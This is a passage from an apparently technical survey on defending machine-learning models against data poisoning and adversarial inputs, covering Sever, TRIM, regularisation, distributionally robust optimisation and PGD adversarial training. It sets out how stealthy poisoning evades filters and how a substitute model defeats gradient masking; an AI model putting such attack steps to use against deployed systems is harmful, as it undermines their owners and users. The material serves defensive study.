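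Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a filter implemented directly from the theory was so cautious that it often removed nothing. They instead tuned the cut-off until the filter removed between half and one and a half times the expected share of poison. In tests on artificial data with 10% poison and 100 to 400 dimensions, the tuned filter's error nearly matched that of the mean of the honest points alone, while the errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median and RANSAC all grew with the number of dimensions. The tuning requires a reasonable estimate of α, which a defender, unlike an experimenter, may not have.

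### From averages to models

Fitting most models involves an average, even though the models themselves are not averages of data points. The gradient of an example's loss shows how strongly, and in which direction, that example pulls on the model's parameters. Training settles where these pulls average to zero. For poison to have much effect, its gradients must be large and point in a similar direction, which is the pattern the filter detects. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the filter to gradients.

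Their algorithm, also called Sever, first trains the model in the usual way. It then computes every example's gradient gᵢ, subtracts the average gradient ḡ, and finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most. Each example receives the score

((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)²

Sever removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains the model and repeats. If the honest gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the true average gradient at the final parameters is at most of order σ√α, however many parameters there are. For a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, this also limits how far the model can be from the best one. The guarantee is weaker for a neural network, because parameters with a small gradient may not give a good model. In real data, honest gradients also often vary a lot in a few directions, which makes σ large and the guarantee loose.

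The main test of Sever used 4,137 training emails from the Enron corpus. Without poison, the classifier's error rate was 3%. With 1% poison, the most damaging attack raised it to 7.3% under Sever and to between 13.4% and 20.5% under the alternatives, which included removing the points with the largest loss or gradient. With 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5%. The model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so they had zero gradient and escaped removal. After Sever removed other poisoned emails, the model began to misclassify these and their scores rose. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

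In another test, the researchers predicted how strongly chemical compounds act on a protein. With 10% poison, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they mainly removed honest points, which increased the share of poison. But with a little poison, every method did better than ordinary training on the clean data, apparently because the methods also reduced the effect of some natural outliers in the original data.

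For regression, where the model predicts a number, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a simpler method called TRIM. The defender estimates the number m of honest examples and looks for both the model θ and the set I of m examples that together give the lowest loss:

min over θ and I, with |I| = m, of Σ over i in I of (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)²

Checking every subset would take far too long, so TRIM starts with a random subset and fits a model to it. It then selects the m training examples that the model predicts best, refits the model to them, and repeats these two steps until the loss stops improving. This is a version of the optimistic min-min approach from the previous section, because the defender trusts the data that are easiest to fit.

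Jagielski and colleagues tested the TRIM defence on health, loan and house-price data. In the health data, one attack on a regression model changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin for three quarters of patients, by 93% on average. With TRIM, the mean squared error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. With the Huber loss, a standard robust method that counts large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, the error was up to about 1,300 times as high.

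TRIM depends on a good estimate of m. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports tests in which the defender assumed poisoning levels from 0 to 10%. Error increased both when the estimate was too low, which left poisoned examples in the data, and when it was too high, which removed useful clean examples.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied an attack that aims to change the variance of the training data. The attack targeted a detector of unusual network traffic that used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The detector treats those directions as normal and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. An attacker who sends extra traffic of the right kind during training can increase the variance in the direction of a later attack, so the detector learns to treat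 that direction as normal.

Their defence replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data from their own median. A few extreme values cannot inflate this measure much. In the example with 100 sensor readings, the five false values raise the standard deviation from 1 to about 216, but they raise the median absolute deviation only from 0.67 to about 0.72. An attacker who contributes a small share of the traffic will therefore find it much harder to distort a PCA method that looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation. The attacker can still change the result by contributing a larger share.

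### Poison that looks ordinary

All these defences assume that harmful data stand out by their position, gradients or prediction errors, so an attacker who knows this can choose data that do not. In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks that get past several common methods of removing outliers. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that groups of poisoned points that reinforce one another often have a lower loss than clean data, because the model has adapted to them. A defender who removes the points with the highest loss therefore removes clean data. The Sever experiments used spam attacks from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's work. Sever's results against them are encouraging, although its error was still more than twice that on clean data.

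*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers designed attacks that balance damage against the risk of detection, assuming an attacker who knows the training data and the model but not the defence. They tested TRIM, the Huber loss and Sever on four datasets about loans, heart disease, house prices and energy use. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences gave worse predictions than ordinary training on the same poisoned data. Even when the attacker ignored detection, some defences helped only while the share of poisoned data was low, for example below 15%. The results for neural networks were similar.

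A defence against poisoning can increase the error it is meant to reduce. Suppose that 70 honest readings lie around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds 30 readings of 11.5. The ordinary mean is 10.45. A method like TRIM starts near this value and keeps the 70 readings closest to it. Most of the readings it drops are low honest ones, so the estimate rises, which leaves other low readings further from it. After repeated rounds, the estimate settles at about 11.0, with all the poison kept and 30 honest readings removed. The error has more than doubled, from 0.45 to about 1.0.

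The defender may still be better off trimming, because without it the attacker would have no reason to be subtle and could add 30 readings of 1,000 each, taking the mean to 307. The fair comparison is between the worst attack on a model with the defence and the worst attack on a model without it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues find that stealthier attacks do less damage to an unprotected model, so a defence can be worthwhile even if it does harm against a mild attack. But their results also show that nobody should rely on a defence tested only against conspicuous poison.

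They also propose a defence, BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear model to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It considers an example's prediction error relative to that uncertainty when deciding whether to reject it, so an error that is suspicious where the model is confident may be acceptable where the model is uncertain. BayesClean does not need an estimate of α, and they report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and uses many poisoned examples.

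The guarantees above limit the average loss or the movement of the parameters, so they do not rule out an attack on a single prediction. Such attacks often succeed, but not uniformly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026). They tried to make the model assign each of 100 test images of planes to each of the nine other classes. The poison made up 1% of the training data and consisted of correctly labelled images with changes too small for people to notice.

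The attack's average success rate was 79%. In 59% of cases it worked in all eight attempts, but in 17% it worked less than 40% of the time. To predict which images are vulnerable, the researchers trained clean models from many random starting points and recorded how often each image received the right label during training. Images the models usually got right were harder to poison. For some target classes, the success rate was 47% for these images and 94% for images the models often got wrong.

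A defender can calculate this score before any attack and give extra protection to the most vulnerable inputs, for example by having a person check them. One version of the score does not need the true labels, but both versions require clean training data. The score does not make the other inputs safe, and a success rate of 47% is still high for an attacker who controls only 1% of the data.

### Honest data that look like poison

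The opposite mistake is to treat unusual but honest data as an attack. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Plotting the two main directions of variation produces a recognisable map of Europe, which a small amount of added noise destroys. The filter largely restored the map, but it also removed some of the genuine data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey, and the researchers consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. That is reasonable for recovering the overall map, but a medical model trained on the filtered data could serve patients from those regions badly.

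Better tuning alone cannot solve this problem. If a group makes up a smaller share of the data than α, an attacker could have invented all of it, as with the loan and job offers in the spam example. The filter's guarantee also allows it to remove a number of honest points of the same order as the number of poisoned points, which could include an entire small group. The defender therefore needs information besides the data points themselves.

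A defender who knows the group labels can run the filter separately in each group, so that it compares members of a minority with one another. Diakonikolas and colleagues did this with spam and legitimate mail, and it improved Sever's results. But an attacker can concentrate the poison in one group. Suppose that 500 of a dataset's 10,000 records (5%) are poisoned. If they are all in a group with 1,000 honest records, they make up a third of that group. If the group has only 400 honest records, they make up more than half, and even a median can fail. The researchers allowed for this by removing a larger share of the data when the classes were very unequal in size, which increases the risk to honest members of the smaller class.

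Another approach uses a small trusted set of data that the defender has checked. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe Debugging Using Trusted Items, which looks for training examples with a large influence on the model's errors on the trusted set. If that set includes members of a rare group, honest examples from the group should reduce the error and so have a better chance of being kept. Some robust algorithms return a short list of possible answers instead of one, so the defender can wait for trusted evidence before deciding which data are honest.

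The same difficulty arises in federated learning, where participants such as phones or hospitals train a model on their own data and send only updates to a central server, which normally averages them. A malicious participant can send any update, so a natural defence is to replace the average with a median, a trimmed mean or a filter. This works best when honest participants have similar data, because their updates are then close together. But their data often differ, and the server cannot look at the data to find out why an update is unusual.

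Suppose that 100 phones each send an update for one parameter, and no attacker controls any of them. Sixty owners write in one language and their phones send 0, while forty write in another and their phones send 1. The average is 0.4, but the median is 0, so the robust method ignores 40% of the users. The server could train a separate model for each cluster of similar participants, but an attacker could then concentrate on a small cluster, just as an attacker could concentrate on a small group in a dataset.

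Another remedy is to mix the participants before applying the robust method. The server randomly divides the phones into 20 groups of five, averages the updates within each group, and takes the median of the 20 averages. Most groups now contain speakers of both languages, and the median is usually 0.4. However, one attacker can corrupt the average of a whole group. Five attackers among the 100 phones could corrupt five of the 20 averages, which raises the contamination fraction from 5% to 25%. Ten attackers could corrupt half of the averages, which is the median's breakdown point. Without the groups, reaching that point would take fifty attackers.

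## Regularisation and what it protects against

Most developers already use a technique that limits how strongly a model reacts to its data. In regularisation, they add a penalty on the size of the model's weights to the training loss, so a large weight has to reduce the loss by enough to justify itself. The standard examples come from linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum w · x of the input features. Ridge regression minimises

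(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lasso replaces the squared weights with their absolute values, which tends to make many weights exactly zero. Developers mainly use these penalties to stop a model from fitting noise. In a linear model, however, the size of the weights also determines exactly how much damage an attacker can do by altering an input.

### The worst change to one input

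Suppose an attacker can add any change δ to the input x, as long as its size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. Let r = y − w · x be the residual, the model's error before the attack. The attack changes the error to r − w · δ, so the attacker wants w · δ to be as large as possible, with the opposite sign to r. Mathematicians call the largest value of w · δ over all δ of size at most 1 the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. A change of size ε can therefore shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖\*, and because δ and −δ have the same size, the attacker can always shift it in the harmful direction. This gives

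max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − w · (x + δ))² = (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)²

If the limit applies to the p-norm of δ, (Σ |δⱼ|^p)^(1/p), the dual norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The table shows the result for a model with weights (3, −4), a residual of 1 and ε = 0.1. Without an attack, the squared loss is 1.

| Limit on the attacker | Worst change δ | Dual norm of the weights | Worst squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
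| 2-norm (ordinary length) | (−0.06, 0.08) | 2-norm: 5 | (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25 |
| Max-norm (largest change to any feature) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 1-norm: 7 | (1 + 0.7)² = 2.89 |
| 1-norm (sum of the changes) | (0, 0.1) | Max-norm: 4 | (1 + 0.4)² = 1.96 |

The max-norm attacker does the most damage because it can change both features by 0.1 at once. The 1-norm attacker has to divide a total change of 0.1 between the features, and does best by applying it all to the one with the larger weight.

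A defender should therefore penalise the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. Suppose 100 sensors all measure the same temperature, and a model can either give one sensor a weight of 1 or give each sensor a weight of 0.01. Both models make the same predictions on ordinary data. Spreading the weight reduces its 2-norm from 1 to 0.1 and its max-norm from 1 to 0.01, but leaves its 1-norm at 1. Ridge favours spreading the weight, which helps against an attacker with a 2-norm limit but not against one who can shift every sensor slightly. Lasso penalises the right norm for the second attacker, but it penalises both models equally, so it may select the one that relies on a single sensor, and anyone who tampers with that sensor would then control the prediction.

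In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) bound the extra error from such a mismatch. When a model has the smallest 2-norm that fits the data but faces a max-norm attacker, the bound grows with the square root of the number of features. However, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) use the same identity to show that a penalty matched to the attacker can increase reliance on spurious features, which a later section discusses.

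### How this differs from ridge and lasso

Adversarial training of a linear model minimises the average of the worst-case loss above. Multiplying out the square turns this average into

average of r² + 2ε‖w‖\* × (average of |r|) + ε²‖w‖\*²

The first term is the ordinary loss and the other two penalise the weights. In ridge and lasso the developer fixes the strength of the penalty, but here the middle term grows with the residuals. The usual theory for lasso requires λ to rise in proportion to the noise in the data, so the developer has to estimate the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove, however, that for a max-norm attacker a suitable ε does not depend on the noise level, because the residuals already adjust the penalty.

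Adversarial training against a max-norm attacker gives the same model as lasso, and against a 2-norm attacker the same model as ridge, at some value of λ, if the inputs are centred on zero, the true values are positive and no prediction exceeds its true value. The average of |r| then equals the average true value, which the weights cannot change, so the penalty depends only on ‖w‖\*. On records from 442 diabetes patients, lasso and max-norm adversarial training produced almost indistinguishable models over the whole range of penalty strengths. A developer who uses lasso may therefore already have some protection against small max-norm attacks, though without having chosen the radius.

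Adversarial training and ridge regression differ most when the penalty is weak. With a single training example whose input has length 1 and whose true value is 1, adversarial training against a 2-norm attacker minimises (|1 − a| + εa)², where a is the model's prediction. When ε is below 1, raising a towards 1 reduces the first term faster than it increases the second, so the best choice is a = 1, a perfect fit. Once ε exceeds 1, the best choice jumps to a = 0. Ridge gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly as the penalty λ grows.

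Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in models with more parameters than training examples. Below a threshold radius, adversarial training picks the smallest-norm model that fits every training example exactly, including any noise or poison. Raising the radius within this range doesn't change the model, so a defender who trains at a small radius may get no more robustness than at a radius close to zero. At a large enough radius, all the weights are zero. In their simulations, training at a radius different from the attacker's sometimes gave the lowest error under attack.

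### One budget for all the data

Regularisation in classifiers can correspond to a much weaker attacker. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, according to the sign of w · x + b. It usually minimises the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w · x + b), 0), which is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily for the others, together with a penalty on the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that if no linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, then

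Σ hinge loss(xᵢ) + B‖w‖\* = max over Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ B of Σ hinge loss(xᵢ + δᵢ)

The right-hand side describes an attacker with one budget B for the whole training set. Whatever boundary the model uses, at least one example lies on the wrong side, and moving it further in the wrong direction raises its loss by ‖w‖\* per unit of distance. No example's loss can rise faster, so the attacker can do no better than use the entire budget on this example, which adds B‖w‖\* to the loss. The standard SVM penalises the squared norm instead, which gives the same models at a different penalty strength.

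With 1,000 examples and a total budget of 10, the attacker can move one example by 10 or every example by 0.01. A limit of 10 per example would allow a thousand times as much total movement. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor consider such per-example limits too pessimistic for noise, which rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once. That is a good argument for natural variation, but a spammer can alter every message separately. A per-message limit is therefore realistic for evasion, and a penalty that copes well with noise may be far too weak against it.

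The shared budget limits the average distance that examples move, so it corresponds to an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ρ = B/n, as defined earlier. A more general result turns any Wasserstein ball into a penalty. For a ball of order k around the training data, the worst expected loss equals

min over μ ≥ 0 of { μρᵏ + (1/n) Σ max over z′ of [l(h, z′) − μ · dist(z′, zᵢ)ᵏ] }

The number μ works like a price. Instead of facing a fixed limit on movement, the attacker pays μ · distanceᵏ to move an example and does so only if the gain in loss is worth more than that. Suppose that k = 1 and that the loss never rises by more than S per unit of distance. At a price of S no move is profitable, so the worst expected loss is at most

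average training loss + ρS

The ambiguity set has become a penalty on S, the model's greatest sensitivity to its input. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, S is ‖w‖\*. The bound is then exact, because if the penalty per unit of distance for moving an example were any smaller than ‖w‖\*, an attacker could make the loss minus that penalty arbitrarily large by moving the example far enough.

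The squared loss has no such S, since it gets steeper as the error grows, and its worst case over an order-1 ball is infinite. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, cover every order from 2 to infinity, for an attacker who can alter inputs but not labels. They prove that the worst expected squared loss is

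max over t of (1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖\*)², where the average of tᵢᵏ is at most ρᵏ

Each example now has its own perturbation radius tᵢ. At infinite order every radius can be as large as ρ, which gives ordinary adversarial training. At order 2 the attacker does best to make each radius proportional to the residual, and the result simplifies to

(√(average of r²) + ρ‖w‖\*)²

For a max-norm attacker, minimising this is equivalent to the existing square-root lasso method. With the weights (3, −4) again, a 2-norm attacker, ρ = 0.1 and two training examples with residuals of 1 and 3, the average squared loss is 5 without an attack. An infinite-order attacker moves both inputs by 0.1 and raises the loss to 7.25. An order-2 attacker moves them by about 0.045 and 0.134, concentrating on the example that the model already predicts badly, and raises the loss to 7.49.

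Stefansson and colleagues also prove that the average squared prediction error of all these methods on ordinary data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. As in Ribeiro and colleagues' result, the developer can set the radius without knowing the noise level. In Stefansson and colleagues' simulations, the error shrank at the predicted rates at every order they tried. But these guarantees use a radius that also shrinks like 1/√n. As noted earlier, a radius that has to cover a real attack cannot shrink this way, and with a fixed radius the error bound stops shrinking towards zero.

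### Penalties against poisoning

A poisoner's examples can lie far from any honest ones, so a small perturbation radius does not describe them. Regularisation can still help by making the fitted model less sensitive to each example. In the earlier case of 100 sensor readings, five of them false, adding a penalty of λm² to the average squared error changes the estimate m from the mean to the mean divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 1, the poisoned estimate falls from 59.5 to about 29.8. However, the estimate from honest readings also falls, from 10 to 5, and false readings of 1,000,000 would still raise the poisoned estimate to about 25,000.

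An SVM's boundary depends only on some of the training examples, the support vectors. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* points out that this is a risk if an attacker can change labels. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that such an attacker can subvert training, and proposed a correction to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples that an SVM learns from. Papernot and colleagues describe the correction as a regularisation term that makes the model less sensitive to the entries for pairs of different examples.

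Those entries deserve less trust because, in training, the SVM multiplies each similarity by the product of the two examples' labels, and either label may be wrong. If each label is wrong with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the product of two observed labels averages 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the true product. The diagonal entries need no correction because the product of a label with itself is always 1. However, an attacker does not choose labels independently at random, and Biggio and colleagues called their investigation preliminary.

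Later work found that the strength of the penalty matters more than its form. Earlier experiments had suggested that regularised linear classifiers were very vulnerable to poisoning, but they kept the penalty strength, λ, fixed however much poison the attacker added. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), the defender chose λ after the attack, using a small trusted dataset. The attacker designed the poison knowing the training data, the model, the trusted set and how the defender would choose λ.

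They tested logistic regression on three tasks: telling handwritten zeros from eights, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from frogs. Each task had 5,000 training images, of which the attacker replaced up to 35%, and 500 or 1,000 trusted images. The results depended on how the defender set the penalty:

- With no penalty, or with λ tuned on clean data before the attack, the error rose sharply as the poison increased.
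- With a very large fixed λ, the error rose only moderately, but it was higher than normal when there was no attack, especially on the aeroplanes and frogs.
- With λ chosen on the trusted set, the error was close to that of the unpenalised model when there was no poison, and close to that of the heavily penalised model when there was a lot.

The chosen λ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off. Penalties on squared and absolute weights worked about equally well. Ordinary cross-validation cannot replace the trusted set, because it tunes λ on held-out parts of the training data, which also contain poison. A larger trusted set did not always help, since this attacker could also use it to design poison that worked better on new data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also report that regularisation is important in neural networks. The attack affected the later layers more, and a separate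 penalty for each layer could help.

These attacks aimed to increase the overall error, which a trusted set can reveal. If a backdoor leaves that error unchanged, as it may, tuning λ on trusted data without the trigger gives the defender no reason to strengthen the penalty, and the method is unlikely to offer much protection.

### When the model is flat only near the training data

A linear model is equally sensitive everywhere, so a penalty on its weights limits its sensitivity at every input, but a deep neural network's sensitivity varies between inputs. An attacker who changes an input x by a small distance ε can raise the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to x, which suggests penalising that gradient at each training example. But the approximation holds only for very small changes. The Wasserstein bound above also depends on the greatest sensitivity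 at any input, which may be far larger than the gradients at the training examples.

A model with a single input shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose it gives class A the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − 0.95)))

and there is a training example of class A at x = 1. The boundary between the classes is at 0.95, so an attacker who can move the input by slightly more than 0.05 can change the answer. When s = 10, the gradient at the training example is about 2.4. When s = 1,000, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which a computer may round to zero. A penalty on the gradient would strongly favour the second model, although its boundary is in exactly the same place. It would also defeat an attacker who relies on the gradient to decide which way to move the input.

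Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking and discuss two early defences that aimed to make networks less sensitive to small changes. Deep contractive networks, introduced by Gu and colleagues, add a penalty on the squared derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Training approximates the penalty one layer at a time to keep the computation manageable. The networks were more robust in the original tests, but the penalty greatly reduced their capacity to fit complex patterns, which lowered their performance.

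Defensive distillation avoids computing those derivatives. The developer trains one network in the usual way and uses it to assign class probabilities to the training data. A second network then learns from these probabilities instead of the original labels. An image of a seven might be labelled "90% seven, 9% one" instead of "seven", and training on such labels gives the second network smoother outputs. In the original experiments, two gradient-based attacks needed larger changes to the input to fool this network. Other researchers soon found a variant of an existing attack that still worked on one dataset. A simpler version, label smoothing, mixes a little of every class into each label. It helped against a fast attack that takes a single step along the gradient, but not against a slower, more precise one.

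An attacker can also get around masked gradients by using another model, as Papernot and colleagues explain:

1. The attacker sends inputs to the defended model and records its answers.
2. The attacker trains a substitute model to reproduce those answers.
3. The attacker uses the substitute's gradients, which the defence has not flattened, to find harmful changes to inputs.
4. The attacker sends the altered inputs to the defended model.

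The last step often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes on altered inputs, even when trained on different data. In the example above, a substitute with s = 10 and a boundary near 0.95 has a clear gradient at x = 1, so the attacker can see which way to move x. The attacker needs only the defended model's answers, not its parameters or training data. This method defeated defensive distillation, and in tests on commercial services it made a deep network hosted by MetaMind misclassify 84% of altered inputs and a logistic regression model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96%.

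Papernot and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack can evade any defence that hides the gradients without correcting the model's mistakes. A failed gradient-based attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust. A later section describes tests that can reveal gradient masking. To correct the mistakes, training must account for the loss throughout the region the attacker can reach, including the points beyond 0.05 in the example, where the answer changes.

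## Training for the worst distribution or the worst input

Simulating the attack during training is a more direct defence than a penalty. At each step, an imaginary adversary changes the training data to raise the loss, and the developer fits the model to the changed data. Kuhn and colleagues trace this kind of planning for the worst case to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The robustness a model gains from this training depends on what the adversary is allowed to change.

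### Giving hard examples more weight

The simplest adversary can only change how much each training example counts. To train on the worst-fraction loss, also known as conditional value at risk, the developer picks a share β and minimises the average loss of the worst β of the examples. If lᵢ is the loss on example i, this average equals

min over c of { c + (1/β) × average of max(lᵢ − c, 0) }

The best c is the loss at the edge of the worst share, so examples with lower losses have no effect on the gradient.

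No group that makes up at least a share β of the data can have a higher average loss than the worst β of the examples. With β = 5%, the worst-fraction loss is therefore an upper limit on the average training loss of every dialect, age group or hospital that supplies at least that share of the data. The developer does not have to know which groups exist. But a batch of 1,000 examples now provides a gradient from only 50 of them, which makes training noisier, and average accuracy may also fall.

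If the developer does know the groups, group DRO makes better use of that knowledge. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group a weight and repeat three steps:

1. Compute the average loss of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
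3. Update the model to reduce the weighted average of the group losses.

The cow classifier from earlier errs on 1% of grass photographs and 60% of beach photographs. With these error rates as the losses and η = 1, one round raises the weight of the beach group from 50% to 64%. Ten rounds would raise it to 99.7% if the model did not improve.

For convex losses, this procedure approaches the model with the lowest worst-group loss, which limits the expected loss under any mixture of the groups. Large neural networks have no such guarantee. They can also fit every training example, so the loss of every group falls to almost zero and changing the group weights has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO failed in this situation unless they also penalised large model weights more strongly or stopped training early. With that regularisation, accuracy on the worst group rose by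 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Weihua Hu and colleagues (2018) showed that reweighting without groups can return the same classifier as ordinary training. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the adversary can raise the average loss only by moving weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. With β = 20%, an ordinary error rate of 3% becomes a worst-case rate of 15%, and 5% becomes 25%. A model with a lower ordinary error rate never has a higher worst-case rate, so the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one. Developers train with smoother losses, which can give different models, but Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for common classification losses when the model is flexible enough. They attribute this partly to the losses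 and partly to the ambiguity set, which allows too many different shifts. Groups make the set smaller because the adversary has to reweight all the members of a group together.

A more basic limitation of reweighting as a defence against evasion is that it never creates an altered input. Suppose every training input lies on a line, at −1 for one class and +1 for the other. Boundaries at 0 and 0.99 both classify every training example correctly, so both have zero error under any weights. But an attacker can cross the second boundary by moving an input from 1 to 0.98. Reweighting gives the developer no reason to prefer the first boundary, because no training example lies between the two.

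### Moving inputs at a price

Wasserstein DRO allows the adversary to alter inputs. As the previous section explained, a limit on how far the data move is equivalent to a price μ on movement, if the defender chooses the right price. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, skip the choice of a radius and fix the price in advance. For each training example z₀, their algorithm looks for

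max over z of { l(h, z) − μ · dist(z, z₀)² }

It starts at z₀ and takes several small steps in the direction that increases this expression. It then updates the model on the altered examples and repeats.

A large enough penalty for moving inputs makes the adversary's search easy. Suppose that moving an input by δ changes the loss by gδ + δ², where g is the slope of the loss at the original input. With a penalty of 3δ², the adversary's net gain is gδ − 2δ². This curve has a single peak, at δ = g/4, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower one. An input with a slope of 1 moves by 0.25, and one with a slope of 2 moves by 0.5. With a penalty of δ² or less, the adversary would gain by moving inputs without limit.

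If those two inputs were the whole training set, their root-mean-square movement would be about 0.40. The algorithm would therefore have found the worst distribution in an order-2 Wasserstein ball of that radius. The same calculation also gives a guarantee at every other radius. The average net gain is 0.3125, so no distribution within ρ of the training data can raise the average loss by more than

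0.3125 + 3ρ²

Sinha and colleagues prove that a similar limit holds for new data from the same source, with an added error that shrinks like 1/√n. The extra computation is modest. The main restriction is that the loss must be smooth, which rules out the common ReLU network, whose outputs have sharp corners. If the loss curves steeply, the penalty for moving data must be so large that the adversary barely moves any, which means the guarantee covers only small shifts.

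Two papers from 2026 extend these guarantees. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study how well the best worst-case loss on n training examples estimates the best worst-case loss on the true distribution. If losses lie between 0 and B, the probability that the estimate is too high by more than 2D + t is at most

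exp(−2nt² / B²)

and the same limit applies to an estimate that is too low. The term D measures the complexity of the model family and shrinks towards zero as the data grow, under suitable assumptions. With B = 1 and 50,000 examples, the chance of exceeding 2D by more than 0.01 in a given direction is about one in 22,000. Unlike many earlier results, this one does not need a radius that shrinks as the data grow.

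It also covers a hybrid attacker, who can move an input freely within a fixed radius but incurs a penalty for moving it further. In earlier experiments that Birrell and Shen describe, training against this attacker improved robustness, and reweighting the altered examples improved it further. They prove a similar guarantee for combining the two methods in classification. But the theorems assume that the training examples are independent draws from the true distribution, so they do not cover poisoning. The theorems also apply to the exact solution of the training problem, which an algorithm may not find for a deep network.

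*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) removes the requirement that the loss be smooth or have a limited slope. The method finds the largest rise in loss that a move of each size can cause, then draws the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) above those values. For order-1 distance, the height of the curve at ρ is an upper limit on how much the average loss can rise.

The ordinary error rate, where the loss on each input jumps from 0 to 1, shows why this is useful. Suppose an attacker must move any correctly classified input by at least 2 to change the answer. The concave curve is then a straight line from 0 at distance 0 to 1 at distance 2. At ρ = 0.1 its height is 0.05, so the error rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points. An attacker can cause the full rise by moving 5% of the inputs by 2. A bound based on the steepest slope of the loss would be infinite here, and one based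 on the gradient would wrongly be zero.

### Attacking every input during training

Adversarial training uses a fixed radius ε for each input instead of a price. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced for this purpose. Against an attacker with a max-norm limit, the algorithm repeatedly applies

x′ ← Π( x′ + a · sign(gradient of the loss at x′) )

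The sign gives the harmful direction for each pixel value, a is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to its edge. After the last step, the developer updates the model on x′ with the original label.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses typical settings for small images, with a limit of ε = 8/255, a step size of a = 2/255 and ten steps. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each by up to 8 levels. In a linear model, one large step would find the worst change, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attack must recompute it at each step. Ten steps of 2 levels are enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed range of 16 levels if the gradient changes sign. Each update then takes roughly eleven times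 as much computation as in ordinary training, since the model needs ten gradients for the attack and one for the update.

PGD finds a harmful change, but for deep networks it is not guaranteed to find the worst one, so the developer may be minimising an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Testing has the same problem. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testing with real attacks gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed more often. Their benchmark uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

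On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Madry and colleagues' 2018 model scores 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under attack. The top entry in April 2026, trained with 300 million synthetic images, scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. Another model, MeanSparse, had reached 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a further attack reduced this to 73.10%.

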